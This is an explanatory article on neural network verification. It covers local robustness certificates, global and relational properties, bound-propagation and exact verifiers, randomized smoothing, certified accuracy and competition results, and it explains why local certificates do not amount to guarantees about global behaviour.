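# From local robustness certificates to guarantees about global behaviour

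## Networks, verifiers, and local and global properties

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in a small region around one given input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the certificate might show that the network still classifies a particular image of a 7 as a 7 as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do, but all of them lie close to a single image. A guarantee about global behaviour would also have to cover the other inputs the network could receive, and researchers disagree about which inputs that should include.

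The question grew out of adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that make a network misclassify them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced an adversarial example for every sample they tried. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast method for making them. By 2017, programs such as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) could prove that a given region around an input contained no adversarial examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find an input that breaks it.

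### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function. In much of the verification literature, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A classifier outputs one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function, so a claim about its outputs is a mathematical claim that someone might prove.

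Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

On the input (0.5, 0.5) the first unit produces 1, the second produces 0, and the output is 1. The formula simplifies. Neither input is ever negative, so x₁ + x₂ isn't either, and the first "max" does nothing. When x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit contributes x₁ − x₂ and the total is 2x₁. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second unit contributes nothing and the total is x₁ + x₂. In both cases the output is the larger of the two expressions:

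f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 2x₁)

Athavale and colleagues leave the output as a number. The network becomes a classifier if it accepts an input when f exceeds 1 and rejects it otherwise. This is equivalent to having two classes where "reject" always scores 1, so the margin is the distance between f and 1. The network then accepts every input with x₁ above 0.5 or x₁ + x₂ above 1. In the unit square, the decision boundary runs diagonally from the top left corner to the centre and then straight down.

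Defining robustness also requires a measure of distance between inputs. The usual choice is the largest change in any one coordinate, written ‖x − y‖∞, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.45) are 0.1 apart. The perturbation ball of an input is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of it, and that distance is the radius. Under this measure, the ball in two dimensions is a square.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify measuring changes this way by noting that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. Classifiers react anyway because small changes add up. If a unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the weighted sum by εmn. In the small network, a change of 0.01 in each input moves f by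 at most 0.02, but the same change could move a unit with 100,000 inputs and weights of size 1 by 1,000. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

### Local, global and relational properties

A verifier can only work on a specification, which is a precise statement of what it is to prove. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes specifications as a condition on the inputs followed by a condition on the outputs: whenever the first is true, the second must be true too. For local robustness, the condition on the inputs is membership of the perturbation ball, and the condition on the outputs is an unchanged answer. With x₀ for the given input, ε for the radius and I for the input space, the definition is:

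∀x ∈ I: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

In words, the network assigns the same class as x₀ to every x in the input space whose coordinates each differ from the corresponding coordinates of x₀ by at most ε.

At x₀ = (0.8, 0.6), f is 1.6 and the network accepts. The output never falls when either input rises, so its lowest value in the ball of radius 0.1 is at the corner (0.7, 0.5), where f is 1.4. The network therefore accepts every input in the ball, and this calculation is a local certificate. The same calculation works for any radius below 0.3. At 0.3 the ball reaches (0.5, 0.3), where f is exactly 1 and the network rejects. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call this limiting distance the maximal safe radius. Their definition of local robustness is slightly stricter than the more common one above, because it requires the true label throughout the ball. Under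 the common definition, a network that gives x₀ and all its neighbours the same wrong label is locally robust.

A global property is a statement about every input, or every pair of inputs, in a stated input space. There is no x₀ in it. One that is true of the small network is

∀x ∈ [0, 1]²: f(x) ≤ 2

or, in words, "on every input in the unit square, the output is at most 2". This is global, but it still concerns inputs one at a time. Were it false, a single input with an output above 2 would be enough to show it.

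Refuting a relational property, by contrast, takes two inputs. The small network satisfies one such property, that raising x₁ while x₂ stays fixed never lowers the output. No single input could contradict this, since an output of 0.7 is too high or too low only in comparison with another output. Albarghouthi gives the example of a model that prices houses, where a larger floor area, with all else equal, should not lower the price. Another relational property is that nearby inputs always get the same decision. The small network rejects (0.499, 0.2) and accepts (0.501, 0.2). Neither decision is wrong alone, but together they violate the property for any radius of 0.002 or more. Every network that gives both decisions has such pairs along the border between them, so workable definitions of global robustness either exempt low-confidence inputs or limit the change in score.

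Local robustness compares f(x) with f(x₀), so it looks relational too, but x₀ is given in advance and only x can vary. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that the essential difference is that a local property has one variable input while global robustness has two. The second variable makes global robustness harder to verify. To check it, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had to give their verifier two copies of the network and let the inputs range over a much larger region. They could check local robustness for networks of several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen units.

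Relational properties are also called hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term in *Hyperproperties* for security policies, such as secure information flow, that cannot be expressed as a condition on single runs of a program. A two-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violation can be shown with a pair of runs.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or leaves it undecided. A counterexample is a concrete input, or pair of inputs, that violates the property.

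Counterexamples are the easiest verifier results to trust, because anybody can confirm one by running the network once, without knowing how the verifier found it. For example, let x₀ be (0.549, 0.3), where f is 1.098 and the network accepts, and suppose we ask the verifier whether the network is robust around x₀ at radius 0.05. The input (0.499, 0.3) is inside the ball, but f is 0.998 there and the network rejects it.

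A proof is harder to check, so it matters whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Suppose a program draws 50 random points from the ball just described and reports the network as robust if the network accepts them all. The rejected inputs fill a strip that makes up 1% of the ball, and 50 draws will miss it about three times in five, so the program is unsound. Szegedy and colleagues similarly describe real adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely finds. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the network still correctly classified about half of the images after random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made the network misclassify every image.

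Many sound verifiers work with an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on a region and possibly some that it cannot. Athavale and colleagues compute one for the small network and get an output range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2. The difference comes from the second ReLU, whose input can have either sign. The output never exceeds 2.5, but a verifier cannot prove this from the range 0 to 3 alone, so it should return "undecided". Some verifiers report a suspected violation instead. Fukuda and colleagues call these reports false alarms when they are spurious, and filter them out by running the network on the suspect inputs.

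A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. On the small network, a complete verifier needs only one split. The output is 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. Neither expression can exceed 2 on the unit square, so the maximum output is exactly 2, which proves the bound of 2.5. In larger networks, each ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

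A complete verifier with a time limit still returns "undecided" quite often. Reluplex is complete in theory, and its first serious trial was on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a lower score marks a better action). Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other 4. A second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option under similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable, which suggests that the fault was in the specification.

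Results described as "proved" in this literature often hold only up to rounding error. For example, the proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues added checks that keep the rounding error small, but acknowledge that these do not guarantee soundness.

### Three meanings of "global"

In the strictest sense, a global guarantee covers every input in a bounded space, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. It requires a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. Such a guarantee holds even if an adversary can choose any input in the box, but it also covers many irrelevant inputs. The property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful images, and Albarghouthi remarks that, for image classifiers, most combinations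 of pixels are noise. A network can therefore fail verification because of inputs it will never receive in use.

Other authors use "global" to mean most inputs under an input distribution, which gives the assumed probability of each input arising in use. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) notes that a classifier's correctness is traditionally expressed this way, as a probability of error weighted by how likely each image is, and contrasts this with its own focus on the safety of individual decisions. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) similarly defines a "robustness risk" over a distribution. *gRoMA* (2023) supports this reading by arguing that a safety-critical system may be robust enough if it is sufficiently unlikely to encounter adversarial inputs.

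Here the evidence is a sample and a statistical estimate, and the result depends on the input distribution as much as on the network. If inputs to the small network are distributed uniformly over the unit square, about 3% of them have a neighbour within 0.01 that gets the opposite decision. At least 95% of inputs are then locally robust at radius 0.01, though not all of them are. If the inputs instead cluster around x₁ = 0.5, the 95% claim becomes false even though the network is unchanged. An attacker chooses inputs for the damage they do, so those inputs need not follow the assumed distribution.

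In its widest meaning, "global" covers everything that a deployed system may do. Most people outside the field would understand the word this way, and this meaning is the hardest to turn into a specification. Huang and colleagues concede that even image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match what a human sees. Albarghouthi makes the same point about translating English into Hindi, and adds that he is among those who consider specification harder than verification.

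Even where the network's task is well defined, the system around it may not be. The ACAS Xu proofs cover which advice the networks give for which sensor readings. They don't establish whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work that would combine their method with an analysis of the encounters themselves. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Evidence about a whole system tends to combine proofs about some components, tests of the assembled system, and an argument that connects them. If "accept" in the small network opened a valve, and x₁ were a pressure reading from a faulty gauge, we could not detect the danger from any theorem about f.

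## Proofs about one input region

A local certificate has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. Verifiers do this by bounding each unit's output over the whole region, layer by layer, until they reach the network's final scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the network is proven to classify every input in the region correctly.

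### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It stores a lowest and a highest value for every unit. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the limits are

lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

The small example network adds the outputs of two units, the sum unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the difference unit max(0, x₁ − x₂). Over the unit square, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the interval bound on the output is [0, 3], but the true range is [0, 2]. The output could reach 3 only if the sum unit produced 2, which happens only at (1, 1), while the difference unit produced 1, which happens only at (1, 0). Intervals don't record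 that both units have the same inputs, so they can't prove that the output never exceeds 2.5.

A zonotope keeps track of the shared inputs. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of a few symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂  and  x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

The sum is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference d can have either sign, and no single straight line matches a ReLU on both sides of zero. For d between −1 and 1, however, ReLU(d) always lies between d/2 and d/2 + 0.5, so the zonotope can use d/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where the new symbol e₃ stands for the approximation error. Adding the two units gives

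output = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

which lies in [0, 2.5] and proves the statement. The improvement comes from e₂, which enters the two units with opposite signs and partly cancels. It also depends on a tight error term. Athavale and colleagues got their range of 0 to 3, no better than intervals, because they used an error term twice as large.

The strongest current verifiers mostly use linear bounds, which trap each ReLU between two straight lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the lines used by CROWN, a widely used method of this kind. If the ReLU's input d ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then

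λd ≤ ReLU(d) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound on the output is a linear function of the original inputs.

The choice of slope can determine whether a local certificate succeeds. At x₀ = (0.65, 0.5), the output is 1.3, and the network accepts because the output is above 1. In the ball of radius 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.55, x₂ is at least 0.4, and their difference can have either sign. Interval bounds put the output between 0.95 and 1.7, so they don't prove that the network accepts throughout the ball. The linear lower bound is (1 + λ)x₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and its smallest value in the ball is 0.95 + 0.15λ. With λ = 0 this is no better than the interval bound, but with λ = 1 it is 1.1, which certifies the whole ball. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes using gradient ascent.

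### Exact search

Zonotopes and linear bounds both give an upper bound of 2.5 on the unit square, so neither can prove that the output never exceeds 2.2. Splitting the square by the sign of x₁ − x₂ again settles the question, but only if the verifier keeps the formulas for the sum and the difference. Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, plain intervals still give [0, 3] because they treat the sum and the difference as independent. Adding the formulas gives 2x₁, which lies in [0, 2].

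Exact methods cover all such splits. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, describes each undecided ReLU y = max(0, d) with a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ d,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ d − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these conditions force y = d, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If the solver lets a take fractional values, the problem becomes easy to solve, but the best bound on the small network goes back to 2.5. The relaxed solution puts the difference unit at 0.5 on the input (1, 1), where it actually produces 0. Satisfiability solvers treat the choice between a = 0 and a = 1 as a logical one. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of ReLU states that it finds to be impossible, so it never explores them again.

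Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true or false values for a list of variables so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. To exclude values in between, each variable also gets a pair of units whose difference, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The property to verify is that every input makes at least one clause unit or one of these differences nonzero. A counterexample makes them all zero, so it is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

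This is a worst-case result, and particular instances may be easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The contest includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with exact search. The verifier first bounds the network's output over the whole region. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds the output in each. It drops every case where the bounds prove or disprove the property and splits the rest again. Once every ReLU input in a case has a fixed sign, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. Good bounds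 let the verifier skip most of the 2ⁿ possible sign combinations for n ReLUs.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions from earlier splits in its linear bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of cases at once. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, ten rounds of splitting covered 49,888 cases.

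### Randomized smoothing

A different kind of certificate needs no bounds on the network's layers, and so works for networks of any size that are cheap enough to run many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Starting from an ordinary classifier, they define a smoothed classifier, which answers with the class that the original gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same within the radius

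R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by r. In the worst case, this lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Both probabilities reach one half at r of about 0.64, and beyond that the runner-up could win.

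The radius is a straight-line distance, so it isn't directly comparable with a limit on each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all of them change by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by about 0.0116, or about 3/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than half of 1/255 each.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Even when it is valid, the original network may have an adversarial example very close to the input. The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because testers cannot compute pA and pB exactly and must estimate them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%, so up to ten in 10,000 such certificates could be false on average. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the tester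 can conclude only that pA is at least about 0.99993, which caps R at roughly 3.8σ.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise many local certificates in one number, certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines it as the fraction of test inputs for which the network provably gives the correct label everywhere within the chosen radius. A certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images therefore means 6,000 separate proofs, each about one image and its neighbours.

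It is also a statistical estimate. If the test images are a random sample from some source, and nobody used them to tune the network, a verifier would certify about 60% of new images from that source, give or take one percentage point. The estimate doesn't show which of the new images would pass.

The remaining 40% includes images the network misclassifies, images with a real adversarial example nearby, and images for which the verifier ran out of time. Ladner and colleagues report these groups separately for six recent image classifiers. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200. The radius is the largest change allowed in any one pixel value.

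| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

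At radius 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it could be more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, its figure would rise to 74.61%, against 72.62% for the standard network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took 832 hours of running time in total.

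All six networks went through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. Ordinary training lowers the error on each training image, while certified training also lowers an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in the ball around that image. The most successful methods compute this upper bound with intervals. Interval bounds are generally loose, but training pushes the network towards weights that make them fairly tight. MTL-IBP, the method behind the networks in the table, minimises a weighted average of the upper bound and the error on an adversarial example found by search.

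The drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images, and the weighting controls how much accuracy is lost. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes single published results misleading, since two methods may differ only because their developers chose different compromises. They tuned each method automatically across the whole range of compromises and often beat its published results. In this comparison, recent methods improved on older ones by less than the published results had suggested, especially at larger radii. No method was best throughout. MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates, while another method, SABR, did better where accuracy on unaltered images mattered more.

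### How large a network can be

The competition gives the clearest view of what verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

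Verification of small networks has become much faster since Reluplex. The ACAS Xu benchmark, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 186 problems on networks of 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Reluplex took from seconds to days per problem and left some unfinished. Three tools now solve all 186 within 116 seconds each, and many of the winning tool's proofs took about two seconds.

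For a TinyImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, the best tool settled 178 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN's proofs for this classifier took from under a second to about a minute. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate is not a certified accuracy.

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property. But some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change, so 138 million parameters is an overestimate of the network size that verifiers can handle with a full perturbation ball.

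A network's architecture can matter more than its size for verification. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same attention mechanism as language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. At radius 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

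A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs caution because the benchmark has almost no false properties that could expose an unsound verifier. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark too, had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Even the winner received one such penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT received 94. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

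Memory is another limit because most verifiers need the whole calculation to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split it across two GPUs. On a test network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, splitting the layers themselves cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, this method falls back on intervals for some of the middle layers, and on a six-layer digit classifier the resulting bounds were off by as much as 792.

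An alternative that splits only the storage of the weights gave exactly the same bounds as running on one GPU and saved 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. It saved no memory in a branch-and-bound test on the six-layer digit classifier, where the weights take up 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes for all the open cases take up about 1.5 gigabytes. The experiments measured memory and correctness, so they do not show any gain in speed.

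### Verifying many regions together

Verifying a test set of 10,000 images normally takes 10,000 separate runs of the verifier, even though many of the images look alike. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier designed to share work across images. Merging the perturbation balls at the input fails because the images are too far apart. Even the closest pair of handwritten digits in the standard test set differs by 0.33 in some pixel, much more than a typical radius.

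BaVerLy instead follows each ball separately to a middle layer and merges those that activate similar sets of units. Proving the merged set robust certifies every ball in the batch. If the proof fails, BaVerLy checks one suspect ball alone and continues with the others. It also uses the results of earlier batches to choose the size of the next. On digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the balls one by one, and it cut the average total time from 13 hours to 5. In the best case, it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

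Other researchers reuse proofs. A template is a set of values at some middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right answer. When a new region's bounds at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, if 80% of the regions fit, the verifier avoids about 57% of the layer computations. The net saving is smaller because building the template and checking for matches also take computation.

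Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain why proof sharing often disappoints. If a ReLU is undecided in some region, meaning that its input can have either sign there, it is also undecided in any template that contains that region. A template that contains many regions therefore has every ReLU that is undecided in any of them, and its bounds soon become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the match rate on networks with seven layers of 200 units varied widely with the training method and the type of change allowed.

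Their own tool, FastCert, predicts from a small sample of regions whether templates will save time overall, and skips them if they won't. It averaged 1.13 times the speed of the earlier template method on proofs about images in which an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily. Most of this reuse is between small regions around the same image, and the verifier must still propagate each new region to the template's layer before checking for a match.

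## What a local certificate leaves out

A local certificate is compatible with any behaviour outside its region. The small example network accepts whenever its output f is above 1. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.5), f is never below 1.4, so the network accepts throughout the ball. Now subtract a small pyramid from the output:

g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − 10·max(0, 0.05 − |x₁ − 0.2| − |x₂ − 0.95|)

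The subtracted term is zero unless |x₁ − 0.2| + |x₂ − 0.95| < 0.05. Every input in the certified ball has x₁ of at least 0.7, so g equals f there and the certificate still holds. At (0.2, 0.95) the term is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which lowers the output from 1.15 to 0.65, so g rejects an input that f accepts. Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), g is still an ordinary ReLU network with a few extra units.

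The same construction defeats any finite set of certificates that leaves a gap. Let p be an input outside all the certified regions, and let d be its distance from the nearest one. This distance is positive because there are finitely many regions and each includes its own edge. If the network accepts p, subtract

c·max(0, d − |x₁ − p₁| − … − |xₙ − pₙ|)

and if it rejects p, add the same term. The term is zero in every certified region and equals cd at p, so a large enough c flips the decision at p. The old and new networks then share all the certificates and disagree about p, which means that nobody can work out the answer at p from the certificates alone.

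Certifying more inputs does not produce a global guarantee. Covering the unit square would take 25 square balls of radius 0.1, but covering the space of 784-pixel digit images would take 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Even then, certification would fail for some balls along the decision boundary. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that every classifier on real-valued features that gives more than one answer has inputs that are not robust, however small the radius. In one of its examples, checking only the training data would suggest robustness at every radius below about 0.0054.

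The pyramid is ten times as steep as f at its steepest, so a proven limit on the network's steepness would rule it out. But that limit is a property of the whole network, and local certificates don't establish it.

A developer can run the verifier on each input as it arrives instead of certifying inputs in advance. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes systems that do this and abstain whenever the check fails. Every answer such a system gives has a certificate, so the system's value depends on how useful a certificate is for a new, unlabelled input.

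### Certified answers that are wrong

The common definition of local robustness doesn't involve the true label. If the correct answer at (0.8, 0.5) is "reject", the calculation above certifies a wrong answer throughout the ball. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on labelled test images, but nobody knows the true label of a new input in deployment.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an extreme case in which a noisy classifier picks the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. Under the randomized smoothing formula with σ = 0.5, each input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier ignores its input. A more practical worry is that an attacker may have altered the image before the verifier receives it. If the altered image lies far enough inside the wrong class, the verifier certifies it, and the radius then measures the image's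 distance from a different answer, possibly the right one. Cullen and colleagues add that published radii help attackers by showing them where not to search. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences.

Certificates can still be useful evidence that an answer is right. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, trained small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ignored the labels when certifying. In their summary example, a network classified about 90% of the images correctly and 8% wrongly. Requiring a certificate at a small radius reduced these figures to 80% and 2%. This removed three quarters of the errors and only a ninth of the correct answers, though about one certified answer in 40 was still wrong.

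This benefit shrank when the images were rotated or scaled down. Franco and colleagues' measure amounts to the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. For one convolutional network, the figure was 85.7% on unaltered signs and 69.0% on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees. On signs shrunk to as little as a tenth of their size, it was 50.9%, which is about chance. The network classified only 38.6% of those shrunken signs correctly, so the certified radius stopped indicating which answers were right when errors were common.

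### Certificates far from the training data

Franco and colleagues also prove that ReLU classifiers have valid certificates arbitrarily far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each. An input moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. There, each class's score grows at its own constant rate, so the leading class's margin increases and the certifiable radius grows with the distance. The theorem requires two conditions that look mild, namely that no two classes have identical weights on that piece and that the perturbation ball fits inside it.

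If inputs may leave the unit square, the small network's certifiable radius can grow far from its training data. The network's output is always at least 2x₁, so it accepts every input with x₁ above 0.5. The largest certifiable radius is 0.3 at (0.8, 0.5), 7.5 at (8, 5) and 79.5 at (80, 50), even if every training input lay in the unit square.

Real images can't go that far, because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to experiments, comparing certified radii for familiar images with those for images from unrelated datasets. The results were mixed. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the digit had the larger radius in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the network and the unrelated dataset. For three traffic-sign networks, the sign had a larger radius than an ordinary photograph in only 55 to 60% of comparisons.

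A fourth traffic-sign network was also trained on unrelated images to make it less confident about them. On this network, a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a CIFAR-10 photograph in only 18.9% of comparisons, so a large radius suggested that an image was unfamiliar. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored about 98% or better on the same network, and Franco and colleagues recommend using such a detector alongside certificates.

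### Distance and meaning

The radius in a certificate can include changes that alter what an image shows, although it is meant to include only changes that don't matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The researchers looked for changes within that radius that would make people read one digit as another. Their program found a training image of a different digit, lined it up with the original, and used it as a guide for altering the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

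The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the 100 images altered by the program, as expected from its certificates, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-altered images it agreed with them on 12%, which is about chance. The proof of the 87% figure was correct, but the certified label was no longer right for many of the altered images.

Robust training made this failure more common. Among the program's images whose human label had changed, a network trained without it matched the new human label on 51%, while five robustly trained networks matched it on between 8% and 27%.

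A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since a radius of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later studied attacks at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In a small human study, they showed people images that had fooled their most robust network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

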